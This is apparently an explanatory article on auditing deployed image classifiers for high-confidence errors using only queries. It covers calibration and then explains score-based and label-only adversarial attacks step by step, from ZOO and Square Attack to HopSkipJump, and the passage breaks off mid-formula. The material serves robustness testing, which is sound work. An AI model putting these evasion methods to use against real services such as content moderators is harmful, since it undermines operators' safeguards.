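# Finding confident errors in deployed classifiers through queries alone

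## What counts as a confident error, and what a query returns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort messages into spam and not spam, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Companies usually run the classifier on their own machines and let outsiders use it through an interface. In a *query*, the user sends an input and gets back a label. Many classifiers also return a score called the *confidence*, which should reflect how likely the label is to be right. A *confident error* is a wrong prediction whose confidence is above a threshold the tester sets beforehand, such as 0.9.

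Confident errors deserve separate attention because people use a classifier's confidence score to decide when to rely on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Low confidence triggers these safeguards, so they don't catch confident errors.

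A tester who can only send queries has to find confident errors without the model's code or training data, and with a limited number of queries. One family of methods alters an input little by little until the classifier mislabels it. This raises the questions of how errors produced this way differ from errors on unaltered inputs, and whether any of these errors bear on the failures that matter when people use the system.

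### From logits to confidence

A neural network classifier first computes one number per class, called a *logit*. Logits can be positive or negative and have no natural scale. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the classifier predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.94. The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions with 0.94 confidence are correct 94% of the time, though researchers commonly treat its outputs as probabilities, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does.

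A service's owner can also adjust the scale of its confidence scores. Dividing every logit by a number *T*, the *temperature*, before applying softmax flattens the probabilities when *T* is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1. At *T* = 2 the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops to about 0.74. At *T* = 0.5 it rises above 0.99. The order of the classes, and so the predicted label, stays the same. The owner can therefore change every confidence score without changing any prediction, and an error that counted as confident under a threshold of 0.9 may no longer count. A tester who sees the probabilities of all classes can undo some of this, because the logarithms of those probabilities equal the scaled logits up to a constant that softmax cancels. The tester can then apply any temperature to them from outside the service.

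### Calibration, and why some confident errors are expected

Calibration describes how well a classifier's confidence scores match how often it is correct. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every *p* from 0 to 1, a share *p* of the predictions made with confidence *p* is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it does not show whether any single prediction is correct.

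To check it, a tester needs inputs with known labels. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and works out the accuracy in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it, and an underconfident one rises above it. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

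$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 average 0.70 and 72% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

An audit for confident errors should look directly at the bins near the top of the confidence scale rather than rely on ECE alone. In the example, the classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE adds the sizes of the two errors without regard to direction. *V-ECE* (2026) describes a way to split the total into its overconfident and underconfident parts. ECE also weights each bin by its share of the predictions, so a bin that holds 20 of 1,000 predictions and is off by 0.30 adds only 0.006.

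Guo and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that modern networks are overconfident. Their 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. They reduced the ECE to 1.26% with *temperature scaling*, which means choosing the one value of *T* that best fits labelled examples held back from training.

This claim doesn't hold for some newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models and found them underconfident on data like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and temperature scaling cut this to 0.016. Temperature scaling was less reliable on unfamiliar data. It raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images. So a tester can't assume the direction of the miscalibration,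 or that a correction fitted on clean images will work on the images users send.

A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes confident errors. If it makes 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence, about 50 should be wrong, and having no errors would itself be a sign of miscalibration. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) criticize earlier search methods on these grounds, which counted every error above a confidence threshold as a success, typically 0.65 with two classes. At 70% confidence, 30% of predictions should be wrong, so a search can find many errors by luck. Bennette and colleagues first calibrate their classifiers, then compute the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the confidence scores, which they call the standardized discovery ratio. A single confident error is therefore weak evidence against a classifier.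 Finding more errors than expected, or a group of errors with a common cause, is much better evidence.

Identifying errors requires an *oracle*, a person or process that can say which predictions are wrong, and oracles disagree. Standard calibration methods assume a single correct label per input. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead uses the distribution of annotators' answers. If six of ten annotators see a cat and four see a dog, a prediction of "dog" at 0.97 is an error by majority vote, but the better objection is that 0.97 is too confident for either answer. Auditors would do well to record such cases separately.

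### Altered inputs and the size of a change

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, usually small, chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits from the MNIST benchmark by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

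Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, the weights have an average size *m*, and every value moves by ε in whichever direction its weight favours. The score then moves by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values. With weights averaging 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, too faint to notice, the score shifts by about 10.5, compared with the winning logit's lead of 3 in the earlier example. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and shift the score by a few hundredths. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like sums for the mechanism to work.

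To compare searches, researchers set a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed, and measure the change with a *norm*. Two norms cover most of the literature:

- The *l2 norm* is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares, take the square root.
- The *l-infinity norm* is the largest change at any one pixel, however many pixels change.

Switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Changing all 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image by 0.01 also gives an l2 norm of 1.0, but an l-infinity norm of only 0.01. An l-infinity budget therefore suits a faint change spread over the whole image, while an l2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels.

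Neither norm measures meaning. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 4 and a 9 that differ by only 2.83 in l2, while random noise with an l2 norm of 4.8 left a 4 perfectly recognisable. An l2 budget of 3 would therefore permit a real change of digit and forbid harmless noise. In l-infinity, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits differed by 0.76, so a budget between those values would permit the noise and forbid the change of digit.

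The budget lets an auditor know the true label of an altered input without checking it. If the change is small enough, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, notes that the attacks it covers rely on this assumption. Goodfellow regards this set-up as a toy game, convenient for basic research but a poor model of real security problems. With unaltered inputs, the oracle has to supply the label, and its time is often the scarcest resource.

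### What the tester can see

The standard terms classify testers by what they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a *white-box* attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between. The practical difference is that someone who holds the model can compute the gradient, or how each pixel affects the error, in one pass, while someone with only query access has to infer it from many answers.

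"Black box" alone is too vague for an audit report. Goodfellow complains that papers use the term for quite different situations, and says they should specify whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the architecture or the parameters, whether the attacker can probe the model, and whether the model returns probabilities or just a class.

A *transfer attack* needs very little access to the target. The tester builds altered inputs against a substitute model that the tester holds, then sends them to the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are, so attackers often use several substitutes at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images were built to fool four networks, and a fifth network that had not been used to build them had an accuracy between 0% and 6% on those images. Training the substitute to copy the target's answers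 also helps, but that requires more queries to the target.

With query access, everything turns on what comes back.

| The interface returns | What the tester can follow | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Every class's response to each small change | Gradients, parameters, training data |
| Scores for the top few classes | Movement among the classes on the list | A rival class that is rising but has not yet made the list |
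| One label | Whether the answer flipped | Confidence, and any progress towards a flip |
| Free text | The label, once someone has extracted it from the wording | Class probabilities, unless the service supplies them separately |

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measures how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier returns less information. The attacks tried to make an ImageNet classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance, within an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The median successful search took 11,550 queries with all scores visible, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. Later methods need far fewer, typically under 1,000 according to NIST. Seeing more of the output does not always help. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based method to use only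 the top score, and it did worse than a method that uses only labels. They suspect that techniques for this setting are underdeveloped, since only one of the attacks they surveyed was designed for top-few scores, even though this is the most likely setting with a commercial interface.

The reference page for Amazon's image-labelling service, *DetectLabels*, gives an example in which a picture of a tulip is labelled "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562 out of 100. Softmax over competing classes could never produce three such scores, so the service must score each label separately, and the tester has to decide whether a right "plant" beside a wrong "tulip" counts as an error. By default the service also drops every label below 55, though the user can lower that limit. Each response includes the model's version number, so a tester can notice if Amazon replaces the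 model during an audit.

Google Cloud's *Method: images.annotate*, the reference page for a beta version, describes two kinds of answer. Ordinary labels come with a score from 0 to 1. For adult or violent content, the service returns only a grade, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which Google chose to keep results stable across model upgrades. Grades give the tester less information than scores, because a small change to the image has no visible effect unless it moves the answer into another grade.

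Confidence is even harder to measure when a model answers in free text. The model can generate a confidence figure if asked, but that figure is also generated text and may not match any internal probability. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models which describe images in words give confidence figures near 100% for objects that were not in the picture.

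### Three things called confident errors

The literature uses the phrase, or close relatives of it, for three different findings.

An *adversarial confident error* is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, like the digits above. A search can succeed without producing one. Searches for the smallest possible change end at the *decision boundary*, where the predicted label flips. The top two classes are tied there, so neither can have a softmax probability above 0.5, and the input must be changed further to reach high confidence. A flip may also correct an error, if the classifier had the original input wrong.

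A *natural confident error* is an unaltered input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Bennette and colleagues describe a classifier that was trained on dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats and labels light-furred dogs as cats with high confidence. Researchers call such cases *unknown unknowns* because they can't be identified from the model's confidence score, so finding them requires an oracle.

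A *confidence shift* changes a classifier's confidence score but not its label. For example, if someone alters a scan that the classifier already misreads, its confidence might rise from 0.60 to 0.95. Accuracy is unchanged, but if the hospital sends only cases below 0.90 to a doctor, a doctor will no longer review this one. A tester who receives only labels would see no change.

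## Searching when the classifier returns scores

When a classifier returns scores, a tester can see whether a change to the input brought the classifier closer to a mistake, even if the label stayed the same. A *score-based search* reduces the scores to one number and tries to lower it, in one of two main ways. *Gradient estimation* uses a batch of queries to estimate which way to move the input, then moves it. *Random search* tries a change and keeps it if the number falls.

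### The margin loss

The usual number is the *margin loss*, which is the score of the true class minus the best score of any other class:

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

Here *y* is the true class of input *x*, and *f<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the score for class *k*. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, zero at a tie, and negative when it is wrong. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, with the first class true, the margin is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. The goal of the search is to minimize the margin while keeping the altered input a valid image within the perturbation budget.

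The tester has to fix *y* at the start. If the tester instead subtracts the second-highest score from the highest at every query, the result will never be negative, because the two classes swap ranks when the label flips.

The scores don't have to be probabilities. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) takes the logarithm of each probability, because well-trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one class. Suppose the logits are 12, 2 and 0, and a change to the image lowers the first to 11. The top probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99986, but the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities falls from 10 to 9. That difference equals the gap between the top two logits, so the tester recovers a signal that softmax had almost removed from the probabilities.

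The formula above is for an *untargeted* search, which accepts any wrong label. A *targeted* search looks for one particular wrong label, such as "healthy" for a diseased scan, and subtracts that label's score from the highest score among the other labels. Targeted search is harder when there are many classes. With two classes, the two searches are the same.

A tester with only query access can find the margin at any input with one query, but can't compute its gradient directly. Comparing the margins at two nearby inputs gives the slope between them, and every method below relies on such comparisons.

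### Estimating the gradient

The most direct method measures one pixel value at a time. The tester raises value *i* by a small amount *h* and sends a query, lowers it by *h* and sends another, and divides the difference by the distance between the two inputs:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is a change to value *i* alone. The ZOO attack, named after zeroth-order optimisation (which uses only a function's values), sets *h* to 0.0001. A colour image 299 pixels square has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value, and a search may need hundreds of gradients.

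Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, using 256 queries, then update those values and pick again. They also search over a small pattern, 32 pixels square, and enlarge it to the size of the image before adding it. This cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images, they switch to larger patterns as the search goes on and concentrate on the regions where the pixels have changed most.

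With the small pattern, ZOO fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, on 88.9% of 150 images within a limit of 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, per image. A harder test tried to make the network label a photograph "grand piano" when it had originally labelled it "bagel" with 97.0% confidence. The label first flipped in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. At the end of the search, "grand piano" ranked first among 1,000 classes, but its probability was only slightly higher than the roughly 0.6% for "bagel", so the error was far from confident.

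A cheaper approach changes all the pixels at once, in random directions. Ilyas and colleagues used a version of natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method. The tester draws *m* random patterns *u<sub>i</sub>*, with each value drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and queries the image with each pattern added and with it subtracted:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\bigr]\, u_i$$

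The bracket measures how steeply the margin changes along a pattern. Multiplying it by the pattern gives steep directions more weight, and the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient. The tester can now choose how many queries to use per estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50, with a nudge size σ of 0.001. They then moved every pixel value a fixed step in the direction of the sign of its estimated slope, cut back any change that exceeded the budget, and repeated the process. They used the probability of the target label as their loss, but the procedure is the same with the margin. The targeted searches mentioned earlier used this method and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 gradient estimates.

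Each of those estimates is very poor. With 25 pairs of queries and 268,203 unknowns, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The search still works because small gains add up over many steps and because networks are easy to fool with a rough direction. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested the second reason with a single-step attack that used the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of pixel values and random signs for the rest. It fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

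The same paper proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, which is the best possible estimator if the tester knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any reduction in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and the paper identifies two useful kinds. The gradient changes little from one step of the search to the next (the cosine between successive gradients was typically about 0.9), so the last estimate is a good first guess. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so a tester can treat a square tile of pixels as one unknown. Tiles 6 pixels wide cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

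Their attack, *Bandits*, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the result of the move actually made. It keeps a running guess of the best direction and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random pattern and make two versions of the guess, one with a little of the pattern added and one with it subtracted.
2. Nudge the image along each version, with one query for each.
3. Shift the guess towards the version that did better.
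4. Move the image along the new guess, and carry the guess into the next round.

Each round of Bandits uses two queries, compared with 50 for an NES estimate. On Inception-v3, with an l-infinity budget and at most 10,000 queries per image, Bandits failed on 4.6% of images and NES on 22.2%. Successful searches averaged 1,117 queries with Bandits and 1,735 with NES.

Averages like these understate the difference because they leave out failures. A version of Bandits without the tiles averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES, but it failed half as often, and the extra images it solved were hard. On the images that NES also solved, it averaged 1,214 queries, and the full version averaged 703. An auditor should compare two search tools on the images that both solve, and report failures separately.

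### Random search

A tester can search without knowing the slope by trying a change and checking whether the margin falls. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used this idea for SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, and their implementation takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The tester picks a step size ε and a set of directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The tester picks a direction at random, adds ε times that direction to the image and sends a query. If the margin falls, the tester keeps the change. If not, the tester tries subtracting the same amount instead, and if that fails too, leaves the image unchanged and doesn't try that direction again.

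Suppose a greyscale photograph shows a cat, the strongest rival label is "dog", and ε is 0.2. A search might go like this:

| Query | Change tried | Cat | Dog | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Starting point |
| 2 | Pixel A + 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.57 | Undo |
| 3 | Pixel A − 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 | Keep |
| 4 | Pixel B + 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Keep |
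| 5 | Pixel C + 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | Undo |
| 6 | Pixel C − 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 | Undo, drop pixel C |
| 7 | Pixel D + 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.03 | Keep; the label is now "dog" |

The search took seven queries and changed three pixels. SimBA minimizes the probability of the true class rather than the margin, but here that would have led to the same decisions. The classifier now misclassifies the image with a confidence of 0.46, which is too low to count as a confident error at a threshold of 0.9.

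The size of the change is easy to work out. Because the directions are at right angles, their squared lengths simply add up. Each kept step contributes ε², so after *T* directions

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \sqrt{T}$$

where δ is the total change to the image. In the example the three kept steps give an l2 norm of 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35, under the limit of 0.4 for four directions. A tester with an l2 budget of 4 and a step of 0.2 can afford 400 kept steps. Halving the step to 0.1 allows 1,600, so smaller steps give finer control but use up many more queries.

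In untargeted tests on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries and an average l2 norm of 3.98. Targeted searches averaged 7,899 queries. Guo and colleagues also tried directions from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which spread a smooth wave across the whole image. Either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the true class's probability for 98% of these directions, compared with 73% for single pixels. Using the waves reduced the untargeted average to 1,283 queries, but slightly more searches failed.

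SimBA takes small steps and never returns to a direction to undo a step that later turns out badly. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point to both as weaknesses. Their own attack uses the full perturbation budget from the first query. The l-infinity version always moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, except where that would leave the valid range, so the search only has to choose the direction for each value.

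The search starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down. At each step, it then picks a square at a random position, draws a new direction for each colour channel within it, and queries the classifier. It keeps the new square if the margin falls. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

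The square shape suits many image networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A patch has its largest possible effect on a filter that fits entirely inside it. A 10 by 10 pixel patch has room for a 3 by 3 filter in 64 positions. A 4 by 25 patch has the same area but only 46 positions, and 100 scattered pixels may have none. Consistent with this, the attack on ResNet-50 needed the fewest queries with squares, averaging 73, compared with 93 for rectangles and 339 for scattered pixels.

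With an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image tested. Bandits failed on 1.4% of the images and averaged 727 queries. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes it starts with were enough to fool the network on at least half of the images. For those images, the result reflects the network's sensitivity to stripes more than the effectiveness of the search.

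The advantage is smaller in l2, where changing one part of the image leaves less of the budget for other parts. With an l2 budget of 5, Square Attack failed on 0.7% of images for ResNet-50, and SimBA with DCT waves failed on 12.7%. SimBA's own tests gave a failure rate of 2.2% for the same version, but the two SimBA rates aren't directly comparable because those tests had no such cap on the size of the change. Their 10,000 steps of 0.2 could in principle reach an l2 norm of 20.

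### GreedyPixel and the help of a surrogate

ZOO, NES, Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack are all *query-only*, meaning they use only the target's answers. Many newer attacks also use a *surrogate*, a model that the tester holds and hopes is similar to the target, like the substitute in a transfer attack. In an audit, a suitable surrogate may not exist for a specialised classifier, and if the tester does use one, the results depend partly on which one they choose.

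*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the image pixel by pixel. A pixel has three colour values, and each can go up or down by the full budget, which makes eight combinations. The attack queries all eight and keeps the one with the lowest margin if it improves on the current image. The surrogate is used only to order the pixels, starting with those that have the steepest slopes on it. Replacing that order with a random one makes the method query-only.

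The paper's main tests use an l-infinity budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, which is less than a third of the 0.05 in the older papers. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with at most 20,000 queries per image, were:

| Attack | Uses a surrogate | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | Yes | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| GreedyPixel, random order | No | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| GFCS (2022) | Yes | 42.2% | 12,217 |
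| SQBA (2024) | Yes | 21.6% | 15,538 |
| GAA (2025) | Yes, with no queries to the target | 19.5% | 0 |
| OPS (2025) | Yes, with no queries to the target | 16.1% | 0 |

Most of GreedyPixel's success comes from the queries, and the surrogate adds about five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues used the target itself as the surrogate, success rose to 86.1%, which suggests how much a perfect ordering would help. The two 2025 attacks that rely on a surrogate alone did much worse than either version.

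The paper calls GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but its comparison leaves out Square Attack, so the claim is unproven. The older figures can't settle the matter, because they come from a larger query budget and because GreedyPixel's averages appear to count failed searches at the full limit, while Square Attack's count only successes. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still lists the older Bandits and Square Attack among the main score-based attacks that a defence has to withstand.

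GreedyPixel changes pictures very little, which helps an auditor who has to argue that the true label stayed the same. In a study with 30 participants, people judged 49 of 50 ImageNet pictures it had altered to be indistinguishable from the originals.

### Choosing a method

**Size of the input.** Restricting the search to patterns, tiles or waves helps more when the input has more values. GreedyPixel doesn't restrict its search this way, so the number of queries it needs grows with the number of pixels. One pass takes 8,192 queries for an image 32 pixels square and 401,408 for one 224 pixels square. With a limit of 20,000 queries, its success rate on ImageNet pictures was 98.8% at 64 pixels square and 60.0% at 224. Raising the limit to 100,000 increased the rate on the larger images to 98.1%. Restricting the search may not help with small images. In targeted tests on CIFAR-10, whose images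 are 32 pixels square, SimBA needed 322 queries with single pixels and 353 with waves.

A restricted search can also miss errors. Chen and colleagues chose the bagel photograph because ZOO had found no error of any kind for it with the small pattern. Larger patterns then led to "grand piano". In SimBA's targeted tests on ImageNet, searches using waves still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while searches using single pixels eventually succeeded on every image. It makes sense to start with a restricted search and widen it before recording a failure.

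**Norm and purpose.** Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient estimation works better for finding the smallest possible change, while random search works better when the size of the change has a fixed limit, especially in l-infinity. This is probably because good l-infinity changes tend to be as large as the limit allows. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 images altered by a strong white-box attack and found that 70% of the changes were at the limit. Square Attack starts with changes of that size, so its results don't show how far an input was from an error. Measuring that distance requires a method that tries to keep the change small.

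Gradient estimation with tiny steps is sensitive to noise in the scores because it divides a small difference by a small number. Suppose a service rounds its scores to four decimal places. Each score can then be off by up to 0.00005, and the difference between two scores by up to 0.0001. ZOO divides that difference by 0.0002, so its estimated slope can be off by up to 0.5. If the true slope is 0.01, the error can be 50 times as large as the slope. A SimBA step of 0.2 along the same slope changes the score by 0.002, which is 20 times the largest rounding error in the difference.

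Larger steps also make gradient estimates more reliable, though somewhat less accurate, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry treat the step size as a parameter to tune. If the noise is random, a tester can repeat each query and average the answers, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries. In random search, a score that is too low by chance becomes the one to beat, and the search may then reject good changes, so it helps to query the current image again from time to time. Averaging does not help against a defence that alters the scores in a fixed way, like the one Javeri and colleagues propose.

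Slopes can be misleading even when the scores are exact. Some networks trained to resist attacks have a margin that is nearly flat around each image, or that slopes in unhelpful directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such network on MNIST digits with an l2 budget of 2.5. The network correctly classified 36.0% of the digits after a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts, 32.4% after Bandits, 75.8% after SimBA and 2.4% after Square Attack. Avoiding gradients was not enough by itself, since SimBA is a random search too. Square Attack probably succeeded because it takes large steps.

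**Number of scores returned.** An untargeted search needs only the top label and its score. While the classifier is right, the top score is the true class's score, which is the only one SimBA needs. The search succeeds when another label becomes the top one. If the classifier returns more scores, the tester can also track the highest-scoring wrong label.

Targeted searches are affected far more, because a target label that isn't on the list has no score to follow. Ilyas and colleagues get round this by starting with a picture that the classifier already gives the target label, such as a photograph of a dog, and blending in the original image bit by bit while keeping "dog" on the list. Between blends they use NES to raise the score for "dog". With only the top score visible, this succeeded on 93.6% of images, but it needed over four times as many queries as with all scores visible. The top-score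 attack of Suya and colleagues, a version of Square Attack, clearly outperformed this method within a limit of 100,000 queries, though it mostly did worse than a label-only attack. A tester who sees only one score and wants a particular wrong label may therefore do better with a label-only search.

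## Searching when the classifier returns only a label

If a tester alters a photograph of a cat and the classifier still answers "cat", the tester can't tell from the label alone whether the change brought the photograph closer to being misclassified. *Label-only searches*, also known as decision-based or hard-label attacks, therefore start from an input that already gets a different label, such as random noise or a picture of something else, and move it towards the original while keeping the label different.

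### Turning labels into distances

A score-based search reduces the margin. A label-only search has no margin, so it reduces the distance from the original input *x* to the decision boundary in a chosen direction:

$$g(\theta) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r\theta) \neq y \,\}$$

Here *F* gives the predicted label, *y* is the true label and θ is a direction of length 1. If *g* is small for a direction, a small change in that direction causes an error.

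The tester measures *g* by binary search. Say the starting input lies 80 units from the original, with the boundary 27 units away. The classifier gets the point at 40 units wrong, so the boundary is closer than that. It then gets the point at 20 right, the point at 30 wrong and the point at 25 right, which puts the boundary between 25 and 30. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The tester keeps the far end of the gap, where the label is wrong. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, but not always the nearest.

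As Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, explain, most label-only attacks repeat the same round:

1. Find the boundary in the current direction.
2. Look for a change of direction that would shorten the distance.
3. Decide how far to turn, and start again.

Attacks differ mainly in how they divide their queries between measuring the distance to the decision boundary, which takes about ten queries each time, and single-query checks. A check tests the point at the current distance in a new direction. If the classifier gets that point wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. All of these attacks end just past the boundary, where confidence is low.

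### Boundary Attack

The oldest of these methods that works on large networks uses only checks. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start their Boundary Attack from an image of random pixel values, or from a photograph of the target class if they want a particular wrong label. Each step then takes up to two queries:

1. Move the image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and query it.
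2. If the label is still different from the original's, move the image slightly towards the original and query it again. Keep the new image if the label is still different, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts both step sizes during the search. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of them should keep the different label. The attack shortens the moves when far fewer do and lengthens them when half or more do. The step toward the original shrinks as the image gets closer to it, and the search ends when that step is almost zero.

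The classifier labels the starting image correctly, but that label becomes wrong as the search changes the image. In one search that moved from a Dalmatian towards a tiger cat, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled it "Dalmatian".

Running Boundary Attack until it stopped improving took an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 16,000 forward passes through the network and as many backward passes. But Boundary Attack's median squared change was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. Ten runs on one image ended in two different places at similar distances from the original, so a single run gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

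Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the attack used only the top-scoring name. The changes to a few pictures were as small as on the ImageNet networks, but most were much larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise. They counted "none" as a successful result, but an auditor looking for confident errors would have to exclude those cases.

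Label-only search can also help when scores are available but nearly useless. *Defensive distillation* is a training method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their slopes almost vanish. Boundary Attack succeeded on two distilled networks where a simple gradient attack failed. The squared changes it made were only about 17% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST digits, and a little over twice as large for CIFAR-10 images.

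### OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack turns at random. OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump spend queries on finding a good direction first.

OPT treats *g* as a function to minimise and estimates its gradient. It draws *n* random directions *r<sub>i</sub>*, measures how far away the boundary is when the current direction tilts towards each one, and averages them:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[g(\theta) - g(\theta + r_i)\bigr]\, r_i$$

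OPT gives positive weight to directions that shorten the distance and negative weight to those that lengthen it. It then turns towards δ, doubling the size of the turn as long as the distance keeps falling. Each term in the sum and each doubling needs its own binary search. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, distance measurements used 98% of OPT's queries.

Sign-OPT replaces each measured difference in distance with its sign, +1 if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction and −1 if it is farther. One query gives the sign, so an estimate from 200 directions takes 200 queries instead of about 2,000. Distance measurements drop to 23% of all queries.

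HopSkipJump works from a point *x<sub>t</sub>* on the boundary. It nudges that point in many random directions and records on which side of the boundary each nudge lands. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write the estimate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_t + \delta u_i)\,u_i$$

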